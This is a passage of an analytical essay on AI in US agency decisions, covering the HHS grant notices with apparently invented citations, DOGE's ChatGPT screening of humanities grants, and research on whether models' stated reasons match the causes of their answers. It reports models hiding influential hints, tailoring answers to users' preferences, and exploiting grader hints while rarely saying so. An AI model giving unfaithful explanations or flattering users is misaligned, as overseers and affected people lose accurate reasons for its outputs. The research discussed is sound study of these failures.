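The citations bear mainly on the third State Farm ground, an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. Judge Cooper discussed them under a heading that combined this ground with the first two, and he used them to show how little evidence HHS had for body literacy. He had better evidence for this in the Tier 1 notice itself, where HHS acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and in the sworn statement of Calleen Simon of SIECUS, who could find no existing programme that centred on body literacy and met the notice's other conditions. The lack of an existing programme mattered because Congress had reserved Tier 1 money for repeating proven ones.

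Tier 2 exists to test new ideas, so a lack of evidence is less of a problem there. The judge objected that HHS had not explained why every Tier 2 applicant had to work on body literacy when the department had previously funded many other approaches, an objection that seven perfect citations would not have answered.

He also found fault with much that had nothing to do with the footnotes:

- HHS had not defined what it meant to "normalize" teenage sex, so applicants couldn't tell what it prohibited.
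- It had required abstinence education across the board without addressing the evidence that such programmes don't work, and although Congress had funded them separately.
- It had cancelled one grant partly because the teaching materials did not warn that birth control might cause later infertility, a risk that a large body of evidence contradicts.
- It had shortened Tier 1 grants from five years to two and stopped using its own review of which programmes work, without acknowledging that it was changing course.

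The ruling would probably have been the same without the sentence about AI. Much of the evidence on these points came from the plaintiffs' own staff, who have an obvious interest in the case, but HHS had not rebutted it. The judge stressed that his conclusions were tentative. He found only that the policy was "likely" arbitrary and left open whether it also violated the budget law or the First Amendment.

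HHS mainly argued that the judge should not decide these questions at all. It said that disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. It also argued that the plaintiffs could not challenge the notices because they had not applied for the new money, that the notices were invitations and not final decisions, and that Congress had left the choice of programmes to the department. On the merits, it relied on its freedom to change policy and said that a full discussion was impossible at such short notice. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) complained that HHS had hardly defended the policy at all.

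At the hearing, the government's lawyer read the notices more mildly, saying that not every programme would have to address abstinence or body literacy and that teachers could still discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way. Judge Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but "they were proposed by counsel, not the agency", and the notices did not include them. He was applying the Chenery rule, although he cited later decisions for it.

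The same rule would apply to the footnotes. HHS's lawyers couldn't defend the notices by finding seven real articles on body literacy and presenting them in court. Deloitte did much the same in its work for the Australian government when it kept its sentences and replaced the sources cited for them. HHS may still withdraw the notices, read the research and issue new ones. If the research supports the requirement, the fact that it began with a bad footnote won't count against it. The rule makes the agency decide again using real evidence, though officials who have already made up their minds can treat that as a formality.

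### The injunction and what has happened since

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars HHS from implementing the new policy until the judge makes a final decision in the case. HHS therefore can't award money under the June notices, though the judge suggested that it could issue new ones on the old terms.

He did not restore the cancelled grants. They might count as contracts, so it was unclear whether he had the power to restore them, and he saw a substantial risk that the government would never recover any money it wrongly paid out. Although the plaintiffs had won their challenge to the reasons for the cancellations, their programmes remained unfunded. South Seattle Emerald reported that dozens of grants stayed cancelled.

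The dispute has since turned to the unspent funds. On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to have the money held, presumably because unspent funds can lapse at the end of the government's financial year, which was 30 September. HHS responded on 11 September, and the plaintiffs replied on 16 September. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists filings up to that reply and shows no ruling on the request.

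HHS had already had trouble with citations in May 2025, when the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, chaired by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. *The Washington Post* then found that some of its web addresses contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. Officials blamed formatting, as Deloitte would do a few months later, and replaced the report with a corrected version. The report would have been hard to challenge under the APA because it gave nobody any rights or duties. The 2026 notices decided who could receive public money, so the plaintiffs could challenge them in court.

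### Whether courts should ask how a rule was drafted

Agencies may soon use language models to write much more than footnotes. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. People disagree about whether the Administrative Procedure Act is adequate for regulations drafted this way.

On one view, courts need not ask how an agency used AI, because they judge the reasons on the face of the rule. They can uphold the rule or strike it down on those reasons, whether or not a model wrote them. Agency heads have always signed rules that their staff drafted. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Supreme Court said that judges should not question an official about how he reached his decision, and an inquiry into prompts and drafts would come close to that. The HHS case supports this view up to a point. Judge Cooper could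 assess the body literacy requirement without knowing where the footnotes came from, and a legal assistant could expose the footnotes using public websites.

The other side wants minimum standards for using AI in rulemaking, and a record of which parts of a rule it contributed to. I think the best argument for this starts with why courts defer to agencies. Judges give agencies a good deal of latitude on technical questions because they assume that people with expertise have weighed the evidence. A model can write a paragraph that weighs two studies and favors one, and it will read just like a paragraph by a toxicologist who spent a month on them. If nobody at the agency has weighed the studies, the court is deferring to expertise that no one used, and it can't tell this from the text.

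In 2025, Raso compared an AI-drafted rule with the real one. This kind of comparison can show how closely a model matches an agency's text, but not whether officials who received the draft would notice what the model had left out. If the real rule was public before developers trained the model, the model may partly be reproducing it.

Review on the face of the rule also requires somebody to sue. The plaintiffs in the HHS case had lawyers, a large financial stake and only seven references to check. A major regulation can cite hundreds, and many rules never reach a court. Most regulations go through a public comment period before taking effect, and outsiders can use it to report false citations. The APA exempts grants from that step, so HHS's notices took effect without it. Comments are a weaker safeguard if officials leave a model to sort and answer them.

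Even if a check finds invented references, the outcome may not change. The APA requires courts to disregard harmless errors, so an agency caught with three invented references out of 300 would argue that the other 297 were enough to support its decision, and it might be right. But the three would also be a reason to doubt that anyone had read the rest, and a court that looks only at the agency's stated reasons could not easily investigate that.

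Opponents could use a record of AI use to attack sound rules merely because a model had helped with the wording, and officials who feared this might record as little as possible. A general statement that "staff used AI tools in preparing this rule" would be nearly useless to a court or a commenter. A more specific requirement seems easier to defend. For each source, a named official would confirm having opened it and found the passage that supports the claim. The agency would also keep the prompts and outputs for any part in which a model summarised evidence or compared options. The source check would have required HHS to open seven articles for its notices. It would apply whether or not anyone had used AI, so nobody would need to prove where a bad footnote came from.

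## Federal grants screened with one-line answers from ChatGPT

In a lawsuit over humanities grants, it was clear that an official had used ChatGPT because the official had saved its answers in a spreadsheet. In the HHS case, nobody established whether a language model had produced the footnotes.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museums. Over three days in April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body President Trump created that January, chose which grants to cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The Authors Guild and seven grantees brought a second case, which the court combined with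 the first. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

She gave three grounds. DOGE had no legal power over NEH grants, because Congress had given that power to the agency's chair. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because officials chose grants to cancel based on their perceived viewpoint or their association with the Biden administration. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials had sorted grants by the race, religion, sex and other traits of the people the projects concerned.

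The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The Authors Guild (2026) said this reinstated every grant, but The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reported that the government had to withdraw its cancellation letters but did not have to pay the money immediately. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal.

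### The prompt and the answers

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. In response, NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or with grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He now looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated N/A.

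Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from NEH's spreadsheet, always with the same prompt. It began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to "respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the assessments by NEH's reviewers, so ChatGPT didn't get them either. McMahon quoted many of the results, including these:

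| Project | Description in the spreadsheet | ChatGPT's answer, shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *How the City Became Plastic* | A history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980 | Yes. The industry influenced city officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. "#DEI" |
| Boston Symphony Orchestra | Digitising fragile tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes. Preserving the recordings promotes DEI "by sharing valuable cultural heritage". |
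| Colfax Massacre documentary | A film about the worst single act of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War | Yes. The film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". |
| *War Heroes* | Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, from the Second World War to Afghanistan | Yes. Recognising these veterans is "in line with the principles of DEI". |
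| West Texas reading programme | Veterans, serving soldiers and local people discuss literature about war | No. The initiative "focuses on veterans". |

The plastics answer is a fair summary of the project followed by a hashtag, and it gives no reason for the "Yes". At roughly 180 characters, it also exceeded the prompt's length limit. The orchestra answer gives a reason, but it would apply to almost any archive, including the papers of George Washington, which DOGE chose to keep funding.

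Fox's prompt made weak reasons likely. The words "at all" set a very low bar, and because he asked for the verdict first, each explanation justified a verdict ChatGPT had already given. Some versions of ChatGPT reason before they answer, but a 120-character line could hold little of that reasoning.

The judge suggested that another cause might be that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy the user. This is plausible, but she had not tested it, and the model sometimes answered "No".

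Comparing the two veterans' projects provides better evidence about causes than any of the explanations. The projects are similar, and the most obvious difference is that one concerned Chinese Americans. McMahon saw a distinction based on race, but the descriptions differ in other ways too. Someone would have to submit one description twice, changing only the words "Chinese American", to be sure that ethnicity made the difference. Researchers have used this method to show that models' stated reasons can omit real causes.

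### Whose reasons they were

Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in lists he sent to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

McDonald read the explanations as arguments and found some of them bad. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". The explanations were useful in a limited way, because some were poor enough for a reader to see that the label had no support, whether or not they identified what had driven the model's answers. But McDonald added in the same email that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

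In court, the government argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Its lawyers wrote that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. She held that when officials adopt AI classifications in this way, the classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

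That settles who is responsible for the labels, but not what Fox thought about each grant. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him, he defended several of the labels. He agreed that the Colfax film was DEI, because "it's focused on a singular race". But he said this months later, in reply to a question about ChatGPT's answer, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in March 2025. For many grants, his only reason at the time may have been that ChatGPT had answered "Yes".

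### The reason in the letters

The grantees received none of these explanations. DOGE staff drafted a standard letter, typed McDonald's signature and sent it from an address outside NEH. In the version dated 1 April, they wrote that the grant no longer served "the agency's needs and priorities", that it failed to comply with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. They did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or anything about the grantee's project. The claim of non-compliance had no basis, because DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken the terms.

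There were therefore three different reasons for ending the Colfax film's grant. ChatGPT's output described the film as dealing with Black civil rights. The officials wanted to end grants they associated with DEI. The reasons given in the letter were changed priorities and a breach of terms.

McMahon mainly examined why the officials cancelled the grants. For the First Amendment claim, she asked whether they had done so because of a perceived viewpoint, whether or not the perception was right. The orchestra won on the same basis as the film-makers, even though its tapes had nothing to do with DEI. She used ChatGPT's answers as evidence of how the officials chose which grants to cancel, and the letters as evidence that DOGE, not McDonald, was in charge.

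She was less careful about what the answers could prove. In her equal protection ruling, she wrote that hundreds of them made clear that ChatGPT had labelled a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or similar trait. This assumes that the explanations gave the model's actual reasons, although she had earlier suggested that the model might have produced them to satisfy Fox. Her conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, because Fox adopted the explanations unchanged and his keyword searches had applied similar criteria without a model.

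The officials' motive was also broader than DEI. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden years. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 of those awarded under Biden. By the judge's count, 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried the DEI label. A "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, but DOGE also cancelled roughly 400 grants without the label, so a "No" did little to protect one. If DOGE meant to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for decisions that officials had already made.

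### The government's other defences

The government did not deny cancelling grants because of their perceived connection with DEI. It argued that a new administration may set its own priorities and need not subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration could prefer different projects in future. But Congress had told NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for taking back money already awarded.

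The government's lawyers also denied that officials had sorted grants by protected traits such as race. If that were true, the court would only need to ask whether the cancellations had a rational basis, such as cutting waste or rewarding merit. The judge thought the evidence flatly contradicted this denial. She added that nobody at DOGE had assessed the grants' merit, and that a project on Jewish women in the Holocaust isn't wasteful just because it concerns Jewish women.

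Another defence was that McDonald had made the final decision. He testified that he had, but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and his email of 1 April suggested that he had not.

The government's best argument on appeal may be that disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, an argument HHS also used. The Supreme Court largely sided with the government in two emergency orders about grants in 2025. McMahon replied that those cases rested on the APA, whereas she was deciding claims under the Constitution and claims that DOGE had acted without any legal authority. The Authors Guild plaintiffs conceded that the Supreme Court's orders appeared to block their APA claims for now, and McMahon left those claims undecided.

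### Pretext and a model's stated reasons

The court therefore never ruled on whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the APA, or whether the reasons in the letters were a pretext, used to hide the real ones.

The leading case is Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). The commerce secretary had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that he could lawfully ask about citizenship, but it sent the decision back because his explanation was contrived. The reason officials give for a decision must be genuine, even if they also have reasons they do not state.

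McMahon cited this case to explain why the plaintiffs were entitled to more evidence. The government had first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, none of which showed how anyone had selected the grants. After she ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more, along with its first evidence that DOGE had used ChatGPT. Fox's spreadsheet, which the grantees had to sue to get, shows each description next to ChatGPT's answer and is a better provenance record than anything Deloitte released.

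In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that AI models raise a problem like pretext. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so a judge reviewing a decision based on the model's output faces a problem similar to the one in the census case.

A grantee who is given the wrong reason for a decision can't contest the actual reason, whether an official concealed it or a model's explanation left it out. In either case, a court that reads only the stated reason may review something that played no part in the decision.

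It fails on motive. Pretext is a finding about what an official was trying to do, and courts normally want strong evidence of bad faith before they look behind the official's explanation. A model can produce an unfaithful explanation without anyone trying to deceive, and relying on that explanation doesn't make an official dishonest. If Fox sincerely thought that the Colfax film was DEI because it concerned one race, that was his actual reason, even if something else had led ChatGPT to answer "Yes". The NEH letters look much more like pretext, and DOGE could have written them without any AI. The government might reply that "the President's agenda" covered its campaign against DEI, but that wouldn't justify the claim of non-compliance.

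The methods of proof differ as well. The plaintiffs in both the census case and the NEH case relied on emails and on testimony from people who knew what had happened. Asking ChatGPT more questions would only produce more explanations that may not reflect how it reached its answers. But an investigator with access to the same model can rerun a decision with one fact changed, which no court can do with an official.

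This complicates Salem's reply to the objection that human minds are opaque too. He argues that courts accept opacity in people because they have no choice, and police procedure instead, whereas agencies can choose whether to use AI. He adds that officials swear an oath and work under whistleblower and transparency laws, none of which applies to a model. These safeguards achieved little at NEH. Fox and Cavanaugh were both government employees, yet the plaintiffs still needed a court order to learn how they had chosen the grants.

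Salem's second argument doesn't depend on motive. It rests on the State Farm rule against relying on factors that Congress did not intend an agency to consider. He reasons that if a model's recommendation depended on such a factor and the agency followed the recommendation, the agency relied on that factor too, perhaps without knowing. He cites a recruitment model that Amazon abandoned after it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

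He goes too far when he suggests that an agency is in some sense considering racist remarks whenever it uses a model trained on social media posts that contain them. Officials have read racist remarks too, and this matters only if the remarks change the decision. But his reasoning seems right where officials adopt a model's verdicts without checking them, because whatever determined the verdict also determined the outcome. It has less force if an official examines the case and reaches a conclusion independently, which at NEH would have required reading the applications.

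## Experiments comparing a model's stated reasons with the causes of its answers

Nobody resubmitted the humanities grants to ChatGPT with one detail of a project changed, so we don't know which details led to its "Yes" answers. Researchers have run this kind of test on other models and questions. They change one factor in the prompt and check whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the model's stated reasons mention that factor, and consider the explanation unfaithful if they don't.

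### How the test works

A government department could run the test on its own briefings. Suppose officials want to know whether a drafting model shifts its recommendations towards whatever the minister prefers. They collect 100 policy questions, each with a file of evidence and four options: expand a programme, keep it, cut it or close it. For each question they take four steps:

1. They give the model the evidence alone and record which option it recommends.
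2. They pick one of the other three options at random.
3. They run the model again on the same evidence, plus a sentence stating that the minister favours the option they picked.
4. They compare the two recommendations, and check whether the second rationale cites the minister's preference.

The choice in step 2 is random because real ministers often favour the option the evidence supports. When they do, a recommendation for that option would look the same whether the model had followed the evidence or the minister.

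Suppose the results are these:

| Recommendation in the second run | Briefings | Rationales that cite the minister's preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed to the minister's option | 34 | 8 |
| Changed to a different option | 6 | 0 |
| Did not change | 60 | 14 |

Of the 34 briefings that changed to the minister's option, 26 give only other reasons, such as cost or weak evaluation results. The usual measure is the share of changed answers whose explanation mentions the factor that caused the change, which here is 8 of 34, or 24%.

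Some of those 34 would have changed without the minister. The software picks each token partly at random, and almost any edit to a prompt can tip a close decision. The six briefings that changed to a different option give a rough idea of how often this happens. Each question had two options that were neither the original recommendation nor the minister's, so chance produced about three changes per option. It presumably produced about three of the changes to the minister's option as well. The corrected measure is

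share naming the factor = A / (C − R)

where C is the number of answers that changed to the suggested option, R is the number of those expected by chance, and A is the number whose explanation names the factor. In this example it is 8/(34 − 3), or 26%.

The correction assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. Officials could avoid this assumption by running the original prompt twice and counting how often the recommendation changed between runs. The correction also assumes that none of the eight rationales citing the minister belongs to a briefing that changed by chance. It matters most when the factor has a weak effect. If only eight briefings had changed, and three of their rationales cited the minister, the share would be 38% before the correction and 60% after.

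Officials could conclude from these results that about 23 of the 26 rationales omit a real cause, but they couldn't tell which ones. To test a single briefing, they would have to run the model on it many times with the minister's preference and many times without it. If the model recommended closure in 18 of 20 runs with the preference and in 1 of 20 without it, they could be fairly sure that the preference caused the recommendation.

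The minister's preference may properly influence a recommendation, since advisers are supposed to take a government's aims into account. But a reader who sees only "weak evaluation results" will think that the evidence alone led to closure, and may not look at it again.

### The first results, from 2023 and 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and asked them to reason step by step before answering. In one version, the prompt included the user's own guess, which was often wrong. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reuses this cue and gives its wording: the user names an answer and adds "but I'm curious to hear what you think".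 In another version, the prompt opened with worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A).

These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models often wrote a chain of reasoning that led to the wrong answer, and of 426 such explanations that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the cue. The researchers also asked the models about ambiguous stories in which only a social stereotype favoured one answer. The models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. A court would want to know about this kind of influence in a case like the humanities grants.

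Both models wrote step-by-step reasoning only because the prompt led them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. Some hints appealed to authority or to the model's own earlier answer. Others gave the model the answer in a way that amounted to cheating, for example by including the code that would grade it. Young (2026), who repeated the experiment on other models in *Lie to Me*, reports that in the original experiment Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not good evidence that it is complete.

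Chen and colleagues also tested whether more training would help. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for its final answers, on the theory that a model that needs its reasoning more might write it down more completely. The share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose modestly and then levelled off. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints to earn reward mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not directly reward explanations that matched it.

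### Replications on newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, from nine families. He ran each on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints modelled on Chen's. He counted a hint as changing the answer only if the model switched to the wrong option the hint pointed to.

He then used two methods to judge whether each explanation acknowledged the hint. In the first, he asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a pipeline searched for telltale words such as "professor", then passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

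| What the prompt added | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags containing an "answer key" | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A statement that the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
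| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4's count, much higher than in Chen's study. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do consistently better. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's, but both tested nominally the same model, so the increase is not evidence of progress. Young suggests that his blunter hints were easier to mention, that he defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the provider may have updated the model.

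The two ways of counting also disagree. When the prompt includes the professor's opinion, the word search passes any reasoning trace that repeats the sentence about the professor, even if the trace then attributes the answer to something else. The word search therefore counts almost no explanations as unfaithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counts nearly half. Young doesn't check either method against human readers, so it is hard to know which is more accurate. Anyone quoting a single percentage from this literature should say what counted as an acknowledgement.

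Young's measure also does not correct for answers that moved to the target by chance. The sixth hint, which reordered the options, gives a rough estimate of how many did, since answers moved to the target in 186 of its 5,976 runs, or 3%. If about as many moved by chance under every hint, correcting for them would raise the rate for the "earlier conversation" hint from 35.5% to about 50%, but the rate for the "unauthorised access" hint only from 79% to 84%. These figures are rough because reordering may itself affect answers, but they suggest that part of the gap between hints is due to chance.

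People who receive a briefing usually see only the final text, not the chain of thought. When Young searched for hint-related words in each, he found them in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence and then suppress it seems too strong, because many of the matches in the reasoning may just restate the prompt, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room for anything else. Still, a department that keeps only the answer loses most of the acknowledgements.

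Another experiment is much closer to the minister example. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people reasonably disagree. In one scenario, the user was preparing for a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers planted the user's political leaning, or another kind of preference, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, such as emails or browsing history. In each place, they either summarized the preference plainly ("explicit") or included raw material from which the model would have to infer it ("implicit").

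Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than most earlier studies. They counted an explanation only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to a preference. A rationale that mentions the minister's preference for closure, then argues for closure as if the evidence required it, would not count. If only three of the eight rationales in the minister example met this standard, the corrected share would fall from 26% to about 10%.

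All 15 models recorded the decision more often when the preference was explicit, and more often when it came in the user's message than in fetched material. The gap between the message and fetched material ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is a problem for policy work, where a minister's views are more likely to reach a model through an old email thread than through an instruction.

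To control for chance, the study also runs each scenario without any preference. It includes an answer only if it takes a stance and the matching answer without the preference did not. This reduces coincidental matches but doesn't eliminate them. Each scenario appeared with preferences for both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match the preference half the time. The answers matched between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Some models may have ignored the fetched emails and agreed with the user by accident, and the measure would count that as silent tailoring. The direction of the gaps is consistent across models, but their size is less certain.

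Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it had affected the answer, the gap between the two places narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because explanations got worse for preferences in the user's message. Telling models that someone would review their reasoning made little difference.

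The researchers then gave transcripts from eight of the models to GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and asked it to rate how much each answer was tailored to the user. Its ratings scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of that came from the prompt and the answer. Adding the reasoning raised the score by 0.02 at most, and for preferences in fetched material the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. A reviewer who reads the chain of thought to look for undue influence may therefore learn little more than one who compares the answer with the minister's known views.

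### Reports of a model's own state

Models also make statements about themselves, such as "I'm confident in this summary", which a reader might use to decide how much to check. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) reversed the usual test by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether statements like these changed.

One experiment asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. The models also had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. In some runs, they had a tool whose description said it would clear "processing strain" and restore a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that it had done so. In others, they had a tool that reported that the system was running normally.

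After the models used the first tool, their distress ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although they were no closer to finishing the task. The neutral tool produced smaller drops. The comparison was needed because models chose when to use a tool, and if they did so when their ratings were high, the ratings might have fallen anyway. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence that all four models fail the test is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When Szeider told models to rate only their actual progress and ignore the tool's language, ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell, while Claude stopped using the tool.

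He offers two interpretations. The ratings may be text that fits a story about relief and reflects nothing inside the model. Or the tool's description may have changed the model's internal state, as a placebo can change a patient's pain, and the ratings may have reported that change accurately. The experiment can't distinguish them. Part of the effect also has an innocent explanation, because the models had no way of knowing that the tool did nothing. A person told that a faulty machine had just been reset might reasonably feel more hopeful too.

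Under any of these interpretations, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. Szeider suggests running the same test on statements of confidence, by adding a message such as "calibration complete" and checking whether confidence rises. A department that prints a model's confidence next to each summary could run this test in an afternoon. But his experiment was about distress, so we don't yet know whether confidence ratings would shift in the same way.

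### Evidence from inside a model

All of these tests treat the model as a closed box. Tracing its computation allows a more direct comparison, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in one way and described another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain how the tracing works:

1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the model using about 30 million "features", many of which correspond to an idea that a person can label, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5".
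2. For a given prompt, they compute which features influenced which others on the way to the output, and draw this as a graph.
3. They remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
4. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Step 4 is another intervention test, but the researchers change something inside the model rather than in the prompt. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, and it answered "Sacramento".

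One of the addition features, which responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, was unexpectedly also active when the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was in effect adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in a different addition feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model can therefore work out a plausible year for a reference without any record of the article, which may partly explain why invented references look so orderly. There is little reason to expect the model to mention addition if someone asked why it had written 1995.

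A model's stated reasons can also match the traced causes of its answer. Given the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model recommended asking about visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile-duct problem. At least part of its original explanation was therefore faithful.

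The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The second network imitates the original imperfectly, and the researchers fill the gaps with "error" terms that they can't interpret. They also take as given where the model directs its attention, so a graph can't show why the model used one passage of a document and not another, or why a briefing relied on one evaluation out of three.

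The imitation may also compute the same output differently from the original, so a trace can be an unfaithful explanation. The interventions in step 4 catch some of these errors, and the researchers put most trust in interventions that change the model's actual output. Finally, each graph explains only one token. A recommendation to close a programme may depend on several pages of earlier tokens, and nobody could trace them all by hand.

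In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which of a model's internal representations it can put into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern would, on average over 1,000 varied prompts, make the model more likely to output that token now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these patterns.

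In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. The model's internal pattern for "Soccer" was active just before it answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. But when they swapped the inside part for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 5%, even though both changes were scaled to the same size. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, that rate fell to zero.

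This would help explain how a factor can shape an answer without appearing in the model's stated reasons. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the pattern for "past" was not among the active ones until the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had been using the information in a form it could not yet put into words. If a minister's preference worked in the same way, the model might answer a later question about it correctly, but it would be working out that answer only when asked.

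A model may also leave out an influence that it could have mentioned. The researchers found concepts in the J-space that never appeared in the output, including "fake" and "fictional" during a safety test. Better questions or training might get a model to report such influences, though those outside the J-space would be harder to elicit. There is some evidence that self-explanations are informative and that training can improve them.

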